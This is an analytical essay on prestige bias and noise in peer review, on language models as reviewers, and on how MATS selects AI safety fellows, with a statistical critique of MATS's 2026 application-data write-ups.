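Older experiments gave less consistent results. Tomkins and colleagues describe a study by Rebecca Blank, who randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. The type of review made little difference to authors from the top and bottom institutions, but those from the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. In another study, Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published papers to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Editors or reviewers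 spotted three of the resubmissions, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. But Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names for comparison, and reviewers are inconsistent enough that the journals might have rejected several anyway.

### Preprints that give the author away

Machine learning conferences matter more to AI safety researchers than finance journals do, but the best evidence from them is observational. ICLR, one of the largest, switched to double-blind review in 2018. It still lets authors post preprints under their own names before decisions are made, so reviewers may well know whose paper they are reading.

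In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025 whose review scores fell near the line between acceptance and rejection. An area chair, a senior researcher who reads the reviews, decides whether to accept these papers. Borderline papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted than papers with the same scores and at least one such author. The gap was 3.4 points among papers with a preprint online and 0.2 points among the rest.

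The gap could arise even if area chairs don't recognise the names and favour them. Two papers with equal scores aren't necessarily equally good, and a chair who reads the whole discussion may notice strengths that the scores miss. Authors also choose whether to post a preprint, and those who do may differ in confidence or seniority. The chair may never have seen the preprint. Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the prestige labels at random to see how often chance would produce such a gap. The 2019–2025 gap didn't stand out from the shuffled results, but the larger gap at ICLR 2026, 2.8 points, did.

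They also compared how often the papers were later cited. If chairs held unknown institutions to a higher standard, accepted papers from those institutions should later do better than equally scored papers from famous ones. They received fewer citations, and so did the rejected papers from unknown institutions. This counts against a higher standard, but not decisively, since a famous affiliation can itself attract citations. Chairs might also be using affiliation as an accurate guide to quality. Borderline papers from both groups would then turn out equally good, and the test would find no difference even though chairs were judging papers by affiliation, which double-blind review is meant to prevent.

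Other observational studies have similar weaknesses. According to *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (2022), Sun and colleagues found that the most prestigious authors' scores at ICLR fell after the switch to double-blind review, but other changes at the conference over the same period could also explain the drop. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) also found that area chairs favoured papers from top-ten institutions over others with the same scores, and traced most of the effect to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Cornell. If prestige alone were responsible, the rest of the top ten should have benefited too.

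### Two committees, the same papers

An author's name influences reviewers most when they are unsure about the work, and they have good reason to be unsure. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%, in 2021.

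Because NeurIPS rejects most papers, two committees will often agree by luck. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35% of them, compared with the actual 23%. The inconsistency is clearer among accepted papers, since about half of those accepted by one committee were rejected by the other in both years.

The committees agreed even less about the very best papers. In 2021 one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This was partly because the organisers also wanted talks of broad interest. Still, reviewers for a fellowship that takes 3% of applicants have to make distinctions about as fine, often with less to read.

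Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for reviewers who mark generously or harshly, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper didn't share. Scores predicted citations seven years later among the rejected papers but not among the 414 accepted ones (a correlation of 0.05). They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. That may be a little harsh, because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which would weaken the correlation even if reviewers had some ability to recognise the best papers.

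Agreement between the committees wouldn't prove that they were right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both judged papers by the number of references.

When marks are this noisy, a reviewer has a respectable reason to look at the name. Suppose, for illustration, that papers from a famous laboratory are one point better, on average, on a ten-point scale. If half the variation in marks is personal opinion, a high mark is partly luck, and the best estimate of a paper's quality is halfway between its mark and the average for papers from similar laboratories. A paper from an unknown laboratory therefore needs a mark one point higher than a paper from the famous laboratory to have the same expected quality.

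With three independent reviews, the reviewers' personal opinions partly cancel out, so the justified deduction for an unknown laboratory drops to a third of a point. But if each reviewer takes off a full point, as would be reasonable for a single review, the average also falls by a full point, three times as much as it should.

### How far AI safety researchers agree

AI safety's nearest equivalent to the NeurIPS experiments comes from Anthropic. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, using expert opinions as the answer key. They had Claude Opus 4.6, one of the company's models, write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They then recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field through MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre.

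Four reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Authors' reputations could not influence the reviewers, because a model had written all the proposals.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, a researcher's preferences matched those of the two colleagues outside the discussion 49% of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance only where researchers said they were strongly confident. In those cases they agreed 68% of the time, though that figure is based on 65 comparisons.

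Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart, and they let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they treated the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer. To estimate how well another human would do, they randomly drew a score for each proposal from the two colleagues who hadn't discussed it with that researcher. The higher-scoring proposal was the one the confident researcher preferred in 77% of the 85 pairs they could check.

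When an experienced researcher is sure and sees a wide gap between two proposals, colleagues usually agree. The 77% agreement applies only to such pairs, and on unfiltered pairs safety researchers agreed about half the time. It also doesn't show how often they were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 68 to 86%, but the true uncertainty is greater because some proposals appear in several pairs. A more conventional measure, which uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

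Agreement across the whole field could be lower, because the ten raters came from two neighbouring organisations and may share tastes that other safety researchers don't. It could also be higher, because the model's proposals had already passed several rounds of filtering, so the raters never saw the really bad ones that everyone would have rejected.

An analysis of the discussions attributed 17% of the disagreements to misreadings of a proposal, 23% to different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, and 21% to different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and tractability. More careful reading would fix the misreadings but wouldn't resolve most of the other disagreements. A reviewer who doubts such a proposal, then learns that a respected researcher wrote it, has some reason to doubt their own opinion instead.

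### Language models as reviewers

Fellowships, including MATS, now use language models to help screen applicants. These models learn from text in which famous universities and good research often appear together, so they may favour applicants from those universities even though they have no careers or friendships to protect.

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024, to assess ten articles from a leading science journal, first as an editor and then as a reviewer. They attributed the articles to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford or one of two little-known public universities nearby. When the listed university was less prestigious, the model scored the same text about 1% lower as editor and 0.6% lower as reviewer. Its rejection rate as reviewer rose from 6.7% to 7.2%, but Howell and colleagues regard that result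 as fragile.

These effects are tiny, and the study could detect them only because it collected about 400,000 responses. But the articles had all been published in a selective journal, so there was little reason to reject any of them. An affiliation could make more difference to a borderline application. Comparing these numbers with those for Smith and Inoua also doesn't show that models are fairer than people, because Howell and colleagues didn't ask any humans to rate the same articles, and a change of university is a much weaker cue than a Nobel prize.

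*Justice in Judgment* (2025), which used machine learning papers, found the same preference more widely. Howell and colleagues summarise its result as a consistent bias across nine models towards highly ranked institutions. The bias was explicit in some models' written responses. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a Google model, often listed a weaker affiliation as a concern and never mentioned a strong one. QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes praised the stronger institution and in a few cases overcompensated and scored the weaker one higher. Even when a model's final ratings looked even-handed, the probabilities it gave to each possible rating could still show a preference.

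These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The audits also covered papers, not fellowship applications, where the applicant's affiliation is part of the submission. Accuracy is also a problem. On the 92 pairs from Anthropic's benchmark, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the human answer 60% of the time, and most of the others did about as well as guessing. A screener that can't tell which proposal is better can rely only on superficial features such as affiliation.

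An organiser can delete the name and university before the model reads anything, which is easier than making a human forget them. But a model can sometimes identify the author from the text alone. GPT-4o-mini did so for six of the ten articles, until Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts. They still think hiding the information is more reliable than telling a model to ignore it, since earlier studies found that such instructions reduce bias only superficially.

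### When to show the name

Good reviewers can learn something useful from an author's name. They can't rerun most experiments, so an author's record of careful work is evidence that the results are sound. *The Peer Review Process*, a review of the subject, adds that reviewers who know the author can compare a manuscript with that person's earlier work, and that anonymity adds administrative work. The American Economic Association gave up double-blind review in 2011, partly because authors' identities were hard to hide and partly because reviewers couldn't spot conflicts of interest. The case for considering track record is particularly strong in AI safety when a company reports an experiment on a model that outsiders can't use. Someone with a hundred papers to read and one free afternoon will also probably do better to start with authors whose earlier results held up than to choose at random.

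Reviewers let an author's name influence their judgement of things it is not evidence about, as the ratings of Smith's figures show. A track record also partly reflects the decisions of earlier reviewers who could see the name. *The present and future of peer review* warns that small biases can accumulate into large disparities when many people make decisions in sequence, as happens when the selectors for each fellowship consider an applicant's previous one. Newcomers lose most, because they have no record and depend on someone reading their work.

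Conference reviewers can judge a paper without knowing who wrote it, but fellowship selectors are choosing a person and have good reason to consider the applicant's past research. That research is far better evidence than the name of a university, and selectors can read at least some of it before they know whose it is.

It seems to matter whether reviewers learn who wrote a paper before or after they score it. At the web search conference, the organisers revealed the authors to everyone once the scores were in. The reviewers who had been blind then changed 41 scores, and those who had known the names all along changed 32, a difference small enough to be chance. The numbers are too low to rule out some influence, but few of the blind reviewers' scores seem to have changed because they learned the names. A fellowship could likewise mark work samples anonymously, record the marks and only then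 open the CVs. Selectors could still move someone up because of a famous laboratory, but they would have to change a written mark and give a reason.

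## How MATS selects its fellows, and what its application data predict

A fellowship that marked applicants before opening their CVs could later check whether the marks or the CVs better predicted good research. No AI safety programme seems to have published that comparison. The closest is MATS's analysis of five cohorts of applicants, which also covers many of the fellows' later ratings and publications.

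The analysis, MATS (2026), is a website of 31 short write-ups dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and has not been peer reviewed. The writer uses the first person and had access to application records and mentors' confidential ratings, so it almost certainly comes from MATS staff or someone working for them. An AI model probably did part of the work, since some of the notes mention CLAUDE.md, a file that normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. The commentary and the tables sometimes disagree, and when they do, the tables are safer to rely on.

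### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS groups its fellows into streams, each with one mentor or several who share a research agenda. The mentors choose their own fellows. For summer 2026, applicants first described their background and motivation and picked one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. MATS then used a language model to remove those who clearly fell short, fewer than one in ten applicants.

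Language models also did the grading at the second stage. On the empirical track, which 1,683 people chose, the grades went into a composite score between 0 and 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering counted for half of technical execution, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. MATS also multiplied the research grade by 1 if an applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if distant.

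The multiplier can change an applicant's score a great deal. A hypothetical applicant who scores 3 for research skills, 2.5 for technical execution and 3 for soft skills would have a composite of 2.83 with directly relevant experience, but 2.23 with distant experience. A good physicist could therefore lose 0.6 points for having worked in a distant field. That is nearly the gap between empirical applicants who reached the final stage, who averaged 2.46, and those rejected at the second, who averaged 1.78. The multiplier may be sensible for a ten-week programme, but it also rewards people who have already found a way to do safety research.

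At the third stage, applicants chose particular streams, and each stream reviewed and ranked its applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got an interview, work test or other interest from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
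| Made at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The 63 people who made a ranking but got no offer went on the waiting list.

The streams also saw advice from a language model, which had compared each applicant with each stream. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model recommended 97.7% of the people whom streams went on to rank. However, it recommended 91% of all 9,143 pairings of applicant and stream, so recommending the same number at random would have included about 91% of the people ranked. Streams ranked 3.0% of the applicants it recommended to them and 0.7% of those it advised against. Streams turned down 97% of all pairings, so almost any rejection would have looked accurate, including the model's, which MATS calls highly accurate. The model's strong recommendations were more useful,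 since streams ranked 5.9% of those applicants, compared with 2.1% of the ones it recommended weakly.

Some applicants reached the streams without a high enough composite score. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes 14 who advanced because they scored in the top 10% on a coding test. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all empirical finalists, but with so few people the 95% interval for the 36% runs from 16% to 61%. MATS concludes that this route "added clear value", because streams ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. That comparison is less fair. Those 14 had an average composite of 0.06, perhaps because they had actually advanced on another track, while the strong coders averaged 2.55.

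Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, runs his own selection in parallel. According to *Neel Nanda MATS applications open (due Aug 29)*, applicants to his stream spend about 12 hours trying to make progress on a research problem, and he wants "the most promising people, not just those with the best credentials". Fourteen of his trainees also went through the main process and failed its second stage. Eight of them still made a ranking, mostly through his own process. The composite may have missed something that shows up when people do research, or Nanda may look for different things than the other mentors do.

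### Before central review

In earlier years, each stream reviewed its own applicants from the start. An older MATS guide says many technical streams required a coding test and most held interviews. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant from 2024 describes choosing among 40 mentors, interviewing with 12 and getting offers from 5. For the cohort just before summer 2026, human reviewers did some central scoring in addition to the streams' own reviews.

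Central grading holds all applicants to one standard, and they don't need to know which mentor might like them. But mentors still decide whom to accept. In summer 2026 they turned down about three-quarters of the applicants who reached their streams, and they could still favor someone from a familiar university or with a referee they knew.

Mentors may also have good reasons to disagree with a central score. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* fits a separate model to each family of streams. Mentors in interpretability streams favoured applicants with high grades in mathematics and research skills, while those in streams working on how to control untrustworthy models favoured software engineering and soft skills. Mentors in streams that test models for dangerous abilities were, if anything, less likely to pick applicants with high grades for soft skills. These estimates are uncertain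 because mentors in each family ranked only 41 to 60 people, but a single composite score probably suits some mentors better than others.

Getting into MATS has become much harder. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who began an application and about 7% of those who completed every stage. The 5.7% for summer 2026 counts completed applications, so the 7% is the better comparison. MATS's *Summer 2022* reports 31 fellows and seven mentors, and its *Summer 2026* gives a planned 120 fellows and 100 mentors. At an acceptance rate of a third, 31 fellows implies roughly a hundred applicants in 2022. Places have therefore grown about fourfold since then, and applications more than twentyfold.

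An employer may reasonably be more impressed by MATS on a CV if the program accepts 6% of applicants than if it accepts 33%. But the acceptance rate could fall only because more weak candidates apply, in which case the fellows would be no better than before.

### What the composite score predicts

MATS reports many results as an AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 means the score predicts no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for the composite across everyone who chose the empirical track. Streams ranked 29% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 2% of those in the bottom three-fifths.

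Most of this success was automatic, because MATS used the composite to decide which applicants the streams would see, and a stream can't rank someone it never sees. Among applicants who reached the streams, the AUC falls to 0.68. But range restriction makes the composite look weaker in this group than it would if the streams had reviewed everyone. The composite's true AUC for predicting streams' choices probably lies between the two figures.

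The exact weights given to the five grades made little difference. MATS chose them by judgement, and its *Are the composite weights right?* tests alternatives on 480 finalists. The official weights gave an AUC of 0.674, and equal weights gave 0.675. Weights fitted to the streams' decisions raised the AUC only to 0.71, even though MATS tested them on the same finalists it had used to fit them.

A test of research taste was about as good as the composite at predicting which finalists streams would rank. In the test, 393 finalists evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that streams ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below them. The test had an AUC of 0.63, against 0.62 for the composite among the same people. Scores on the two were almost unrelated (a correlation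 of 0.03), so each provides information that the other doesn't.

The improvement from combining them was still small. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports a gain of 0.045, with an interval that just includes zero. Adding a score for how applicants prioritised AI risks helped less. The taste test was also easy to game. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools, and their average mark was as high as that of the best honest group, though streams ranked only three of them.

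Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether streams like an applicant, not whether the applicant does good research. The one outside check is a five-hour engineering task that MATS had no part in designing, set by a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI ran jointly. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the marks of the 87 people who finished the task, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. A composite that worked moderately well among all applicants could easily give this result, because the interval is wide and everyone who took the test had already passed several rounds of selection.

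### The coding test

Applicants to MATS cohorts 7.0 through 9.0 (the last before summer 2026) took the same standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. Mentors later rated the fellows' skill in their research area, execution of research, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the programme's mission. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares how scores on the coding test relate to admission and to the average of the four ratings. The intervals here are approximate and come from the published correlations and sample sizes.

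| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | 95% interval for the correlation | Fellows rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.16 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | −0.40 to 0.05 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | −0.21 to 0.25 | 71 |

Applicants who did well on the test were more likely to get in, but mentors didn't rate them any higher than other fellows. MATS calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

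This is less paradoxical because selecting on several qualities at once can weaken or reverse a correlation among the people admitted. Suppose that MATS admitted the top 10% of applicants on an overall impression, which correlated 0.42 with the coding test (giving an AUC of about 0.73) and 0.5 with later performance. If the test correlated 0.2 with performance among all applicants, and all three measures followed a bell curve, that correlation would fall to about 0.03 among those admitted.

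Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.05. On the same assumptions, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 among all applicants, and probably no more than 0.22. The test therefore helped little in choosing between good candidates. It might still have helped weed out people who couldn't program at all, but nobody knows how they would have done as fellows.

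The coding test's correlation with mission alignment was negative in every cohort, at −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. MATS's commentary describes the test's correlations with all four separate ratings as small and inconsistent, but that is true only of the other three. The pooled correlation with mission alignment is about −0.25, with an interval from roughly −0.38 to −0.11, which is unlikely to be chance even after allowing for the number of correlations tested. Perhaps streams accepted excellent programmers who cared less about AI safety, and mentors noticed. Because the averaged rating includes mission alignment, it makes the test look slightly worse at predicting technical work than it was. Even so, the test did not predict technical work well, as its correlation with skill in the research area was −0.06, −0.12 and +0.08.

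The admission figures may also overstate how well the coding test predicts admission. MATS gave a score of zero to anyone it caught cheating. Those applicants presumably weren't admitted, so counting them as the worst coders strengthens the link between low scores and rejection.

### How much an application reveals about a fellow

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* measures how well the whole application predicts mentors' ratings, using R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictors account for. R² was 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 in the three cohorts.

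With samples this small, R² needs a correction. Any predictor, including a column of random numbers, will match the ratings slightly by luck, so R² rises with every predictor one adds. The usual correction for n people and p predictors is:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − p − 1)

For cohort 7.0, MATS lists as predictors the coding test, level of education, and the number of skills in which an applicant was familiar, practised or expert. That makes five predictors if the three skill counts are treated separately. The later cohorts add central reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety, bringing the total to nine.

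| Cohort | Fellows | Predictors assumed | R² | R² expected from random numbers | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| 8.0 | 67 | 9 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 9.0 | 55 | 9 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

In MATS 7.0, the application data predicted no better than random numbers. They predicted clearly better than random numbers in 8.0 and probably did in 9.0, though the 9.0 result was not statistically significant by the usual threshold. If MATS combined the three skill counts into one predictor, the adjusted figures would be slightly higher, at 0.02, 0.26 and 0.15.

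Much of the predictive power seems to come from the central reviewers' scores. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, those four scores alone gave an R² of 0.16 in 8.0 (86 fellows) and 0.18 in 9.0 (59 fellows). Adjusted for sample size and number of predictors, both figures are about 0.12, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. The scores therefore explain only about an eighth of the variation, but with 20 applicants for every place, selecting on them is still much better than picking at random.

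When a language model sorted the same people's skills into the three levels, its ratings predicted performance much less well, with R² of 0.05 and 0.06, or about 0.01 after adjustment. MATS points out that this is an unfair test of its new system, because the summer 2026 composite also included grades for research, engineering and soft skills, which nobody had produced for the older applicants. Still, MATS replaced human scores that had some record of predicting performance with automated scores that did not yet have one.

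These figures also cover only people who got in. The same scores would probably explain more among all applicants. MATS concludes that the best a selector can hope for is to identify people unlikely to succeed, and that fine distinctions near the top are "largely guesswork". The data fit the claim about fine distinctions, but the claim about identifying people unlikely to succeed doesn't follow from them, because the people MATS thought unlikely to succeed never became fellows.

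### How good the mentors' ratings are

Mentors rate fellows on four things, and fellows who score high on one tend to score high on the others. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the four ratings that captures the most variation in them. That average would capture about 25% of the variation if the ratings were unrelated and 100% if they were identical. In four cohorts it captured between 60% and 69%, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between any two ratings.

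MATS attributes this to a halo effect, like the one that raised reviewers' marks for the Nobel laureate's figures and tables. But fellows who run good experiments may also know more about AI safety, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. That would require, for instance, a second person who hasn't met the fellow to rate the experiments.

As a second measure of how fellows did, MATS has reviewers score a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these scores correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. They had almost no relation to whether the fellow later published. The weak agreement between the two measures is a little worrying, even though writing a good plan is different from doing good work over the summer and the rubrics for the plans changed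 between cohorts.

Noise in mentors' ratings limits how well any application could predict them. If two mentors who had both supervised a fellow gave ratings that correlated at 0.5, for example, only half the variation in ratings would reflect anything about the fellow that both could see. Application scores that explained 12% of the total variation would then explain 24% of that half. MATS hasn't published a measure of agreement between mentors, so the actual limit is unknown.

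Mentors' ratings also don't show whether fellows have improved as acceptance rates have fallen. Average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from cohort 6.0 to 9.0, according to MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. MATS reads this as evidence that changes in selection make little difference and that the applicant pool limits the quality of fellows. But mentors may grade fellows relative to others they have known, in which case the average would stay about the same even if fellows improved.

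### Who goes on to publish

Publications don't depend on a mentor's opinion in the same way. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tests whether application data predict which fellows will publish at least one paper after the program. The AUC was 0.72 for cohort 6.0, 0.76 for 7.0, 0.78 for 8.0 and 0.75 for 9.0.

MATS describes this as a moderate signal and warns that the figures are optimistic, because it tested each model on the same fellows it had used to build it. The problem is worse than MATS suggests, because the model for 8.0 had about nine predictors and only 21 fellows, ten of whom had published. With so few people, nine columns of random numbers could sort most of them correctly. By a rough calculation, random predictors would reach an AUC of about 0.71 in 6.0, 0.78 in 7.0, 0.91 in 8.0 and 0.75 in 9.0, or somewhat less if MATS used a method that penalizes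 large coefficients. The real predictors did no better, so although they may well contain useful information, these AUCs are not evidence of it. MATS could find out by building the model on some cohorts and testing it on another.

The sample for 8.0 is so small partly because MATS assigns each fellow to the latest cohort they took part in. MATS lists another 75 people under 8.1, which seems to be the extension that fellows can apply for after the main programme. The model for 8.0 therefore leaves out most of the people who started in that cohort, including those who impressed their mentors enough to stay on. In every cohort from 5 to 8, people listed under extensions were more likely to have published than those who left after the main programme. In the sixth, 31 of 33 extension fellows had published, compared with 26 of 42 of the others. The extension fellows had more funded time to finish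 a paper and had also passed another round of selection.

Fellows from 9.0 also had less time to publish than those from 6.0, about six months compared with about two years, and only 12 of the 87 fellows in 9.0 had published. A model for 9.0 therefore predicts who publishes fast, which will favour people who arrived with a project already under way.

Of the individual predictors, the central reviewers' score for past publications contributed most in 8.0 and 9.0. MATS calls this score its most consistent signal and recommends keeping it. The result comes from the same overfitted models, but it is easy to believe, since people who have published before know how to finish a paper and get it through review.

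Selectors could still read too much into a publication record. An undergraduate in a large, well-funded laboratory has many more chances to become an author than an equally able one at a college where nobody does research. The record can therefore partly reflect a university's advantages, even when selectors never look at the university's name. If selectors judged their choices by later publications, the record would look like an excellent guide, even though it partly measured early access to research groups.

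### University prestige, gender and blind review

The published predictors include an applicant's level of education but not which university they attended. They therefore can't be used to test directly whether graduates of famous universities were more likely to get in or did better as fellows, or whether selectors could learn anything from a university's name that they couldn't learn from the other scores. Prestige could also have affected the grades for research skills and publication record, if the applicant's university was visible to the model or person who gave them.

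Individual cases show that attending a famous university isn't essential for admission. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a fellow accepted by the OpenAI safety stream for autumn 2026 writes that they "didn't go to a top school" and had no machine learning experience on their CV. We can't tell from the post how many similar applicants MATS turned down. MATS could fairly easily test how much university prestige matters by adding the rank of each applicant's university to its existing models and using them to predict admission, then ratings and publications.

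MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares outcomes by gender in three earlier cohorts with those in summer 2026, when review became more centralised and partly blind. The table gives the number of men and women who met the mentors' standard, which for summer 2026 meant an offer or a place on the waiting list.

| Cohort | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 31 of 377 (8.2%) | 14 of 126 (11.1%) |
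| 8.0 | 42 of 597 (7.0%) | 12 of 228 (5.3%) |
| 9.0 | 45 of 484 (9.3%) | 21 of 205 (10.2%) |
| 10.0 (summer 2026) | 76 of 918 (8.3%) | 30 of 430 (7.0%) |

Across the three earlier cohorts, 8.1% of male applicants and 8.4% of female applicants succeeded. Women therefore went from slightly ahead of men to slightly behind, a relative change of 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for that change runs from a loss of nearly six points to a gain of more than two. MATS fairly says that there was no dramatic shift. But when only about 8% of applicants succeed, a change of three or four points would matter a lot to the people affected, and the sample is too small to rule one out.

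Even a clear change would not have shown what blinding does, because MATS introduced the language-model grading and the new composite at the same time, MATS 9.0 had already had some central review, and more than a third of the summer 2026 applicants are missing from the gender figures. Blinding would also affect gender and university prestige differently, since a reviewer who can't see an applicant's name may still see the university, and hiding the university doesn't hide a first name that suggests the applicant's gender.

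Among applicants who gave their gender, women made up about 24% in MATS 7.0 and 31% in summer 2026. The results by race are harder to interpret because many groups are small and the 9.0 data have large gaps.

Blind review is harder to use for the extension. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* says that fellows need a strong research project and their mentor's endorsement, and that about 80% of applicants get in. It doesn't mention hiding fellows' names from reviewers. Reviewers could read a project without knowing whose it was, but a mentor's endorsement is valuable because the mentor knows the fellow.

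### Errors in the analysis

The commentary and the tables contradict each other often enough to suggest that nobody checked one closely against the other.

| Subject | Commentary | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in mentors' ratings that applications explain | Less than 25% | 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0 |
| Applicants with a bachelor's degree as their highest | Growing share | Fell from 44% in 6.0 to 35% in 10.0 |
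| Non-binary applicants | Growing share | Fell from 2.7% in 7.0 to 1.8% in 10.0 |
| Second component of mentors' ratings | About 10–15% of variation | 21–23% |
| Effect of mathematics grades in control streams | Strongly negative | Slightly positive |
| Top tenth of composite scores | Streams ranked 60–70% | No more than 58% |

Streams ranked about 97 people from the top fifth of scorers. The top tenth contains about 168 people, so even if all 97 were in it, streams ranked at most about 58% of the top tenth.

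The error about R² does little harm, because the adjusted figures are below 25% in every cohort. The error about education could mislead people more. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that MATS is attracting people with fewer formal credentials. But the share with doctorates rose from 20% in 6.0 to 28% in 9.0, so applicants were becoming more credentialed over that period. The share then drops to 8% in 10.0, but that column adds up to only 75%, and many of the missing quarter of applicants may have doctorates.

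For the analysis of mentors' ratings, the write-up uses 57 fellows from the 7.0 cohort, but the summary page gives 37. With 37 fellows and five predictors, the cohort's adjusted R² would fall from −0.01 to −0.07, which makes no practical difference.

With so many analyses, some striking results will be flukes. MATS didn't correct for this and relies on seeing the same result in several cohorts, which is reasonable if readers apply that standard strictly. The coding test meets it, because its results were roughly consistent across three cohorts. The differences between families of streams and the results for special routes come from a single cohort, so they are much less reliable.

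### Autumn 2026 and later

MATS has followed some of the analysis's recommendations. One was to make choosing streams optional or easier at the first stage, since applicants and streams tended to find each other late in the process. MATS went further in *Autumn 2026*, where applicants first choose tracks and only those who advance choose streams. Another recommendation was to be clearer about the use of AI. MATS now forbids applicants to use language models for any part of the application unless a form or test explicitly allows it, and may disqualify those who break this rule.

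MATS still uses some form of coding test. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test at the first stage. Those who advance on the empirical track take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, and the coding assessment takes three to five hours. It may be a better test than the one that failed to predict mentors' ratings. MATS had already replaced the standard test with a custom version for summer 2026, and among finalists that version was a weaker predictor of streams' choices (an AUC of 0.61). Finally, MATS matches applicants with streams using mentors' rankings of applicants and applicants' rankings of streams, and each successful applicant gets a single offer.

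MATS described its autumn assessments as covering "the skills most predictive of success". The May analysis gives little support for that, at least if success is measured by mentors' ratings. The best test so far would be mentors' ratings of the summer 2026 fellows, the first MATS chose using the composite. Those fellows had only just started when MATS ran the analysis, and MATS doesn't appear to have published the ratings since.

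## References and personal endorsements in AI safety hiring

When a MATS fellow applies for a job, the employer can ask the fellow's mentor what they were like to work with. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that employers learn most from having worked with a candidate or from a strong endorsement by a trusted colleague with an established reputation. It found that either outweighs credentials, interviews and publications.

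### Why employers prefer people they know

MATS traces this preference to a shortage of senior researchers. Each can supervise only a few juniors before the supervision gets worse, even at organisations with money to hire more. A senior researcher with ten hours a week to spare can supervise five people who need two hours each, but only two who need five. Employers therefore look for people who can work independently from the start, and a publication list is a poor guide to who can. If one of a paper's four authors needed help every day, the other three would know, but the paper wouldn't show it.

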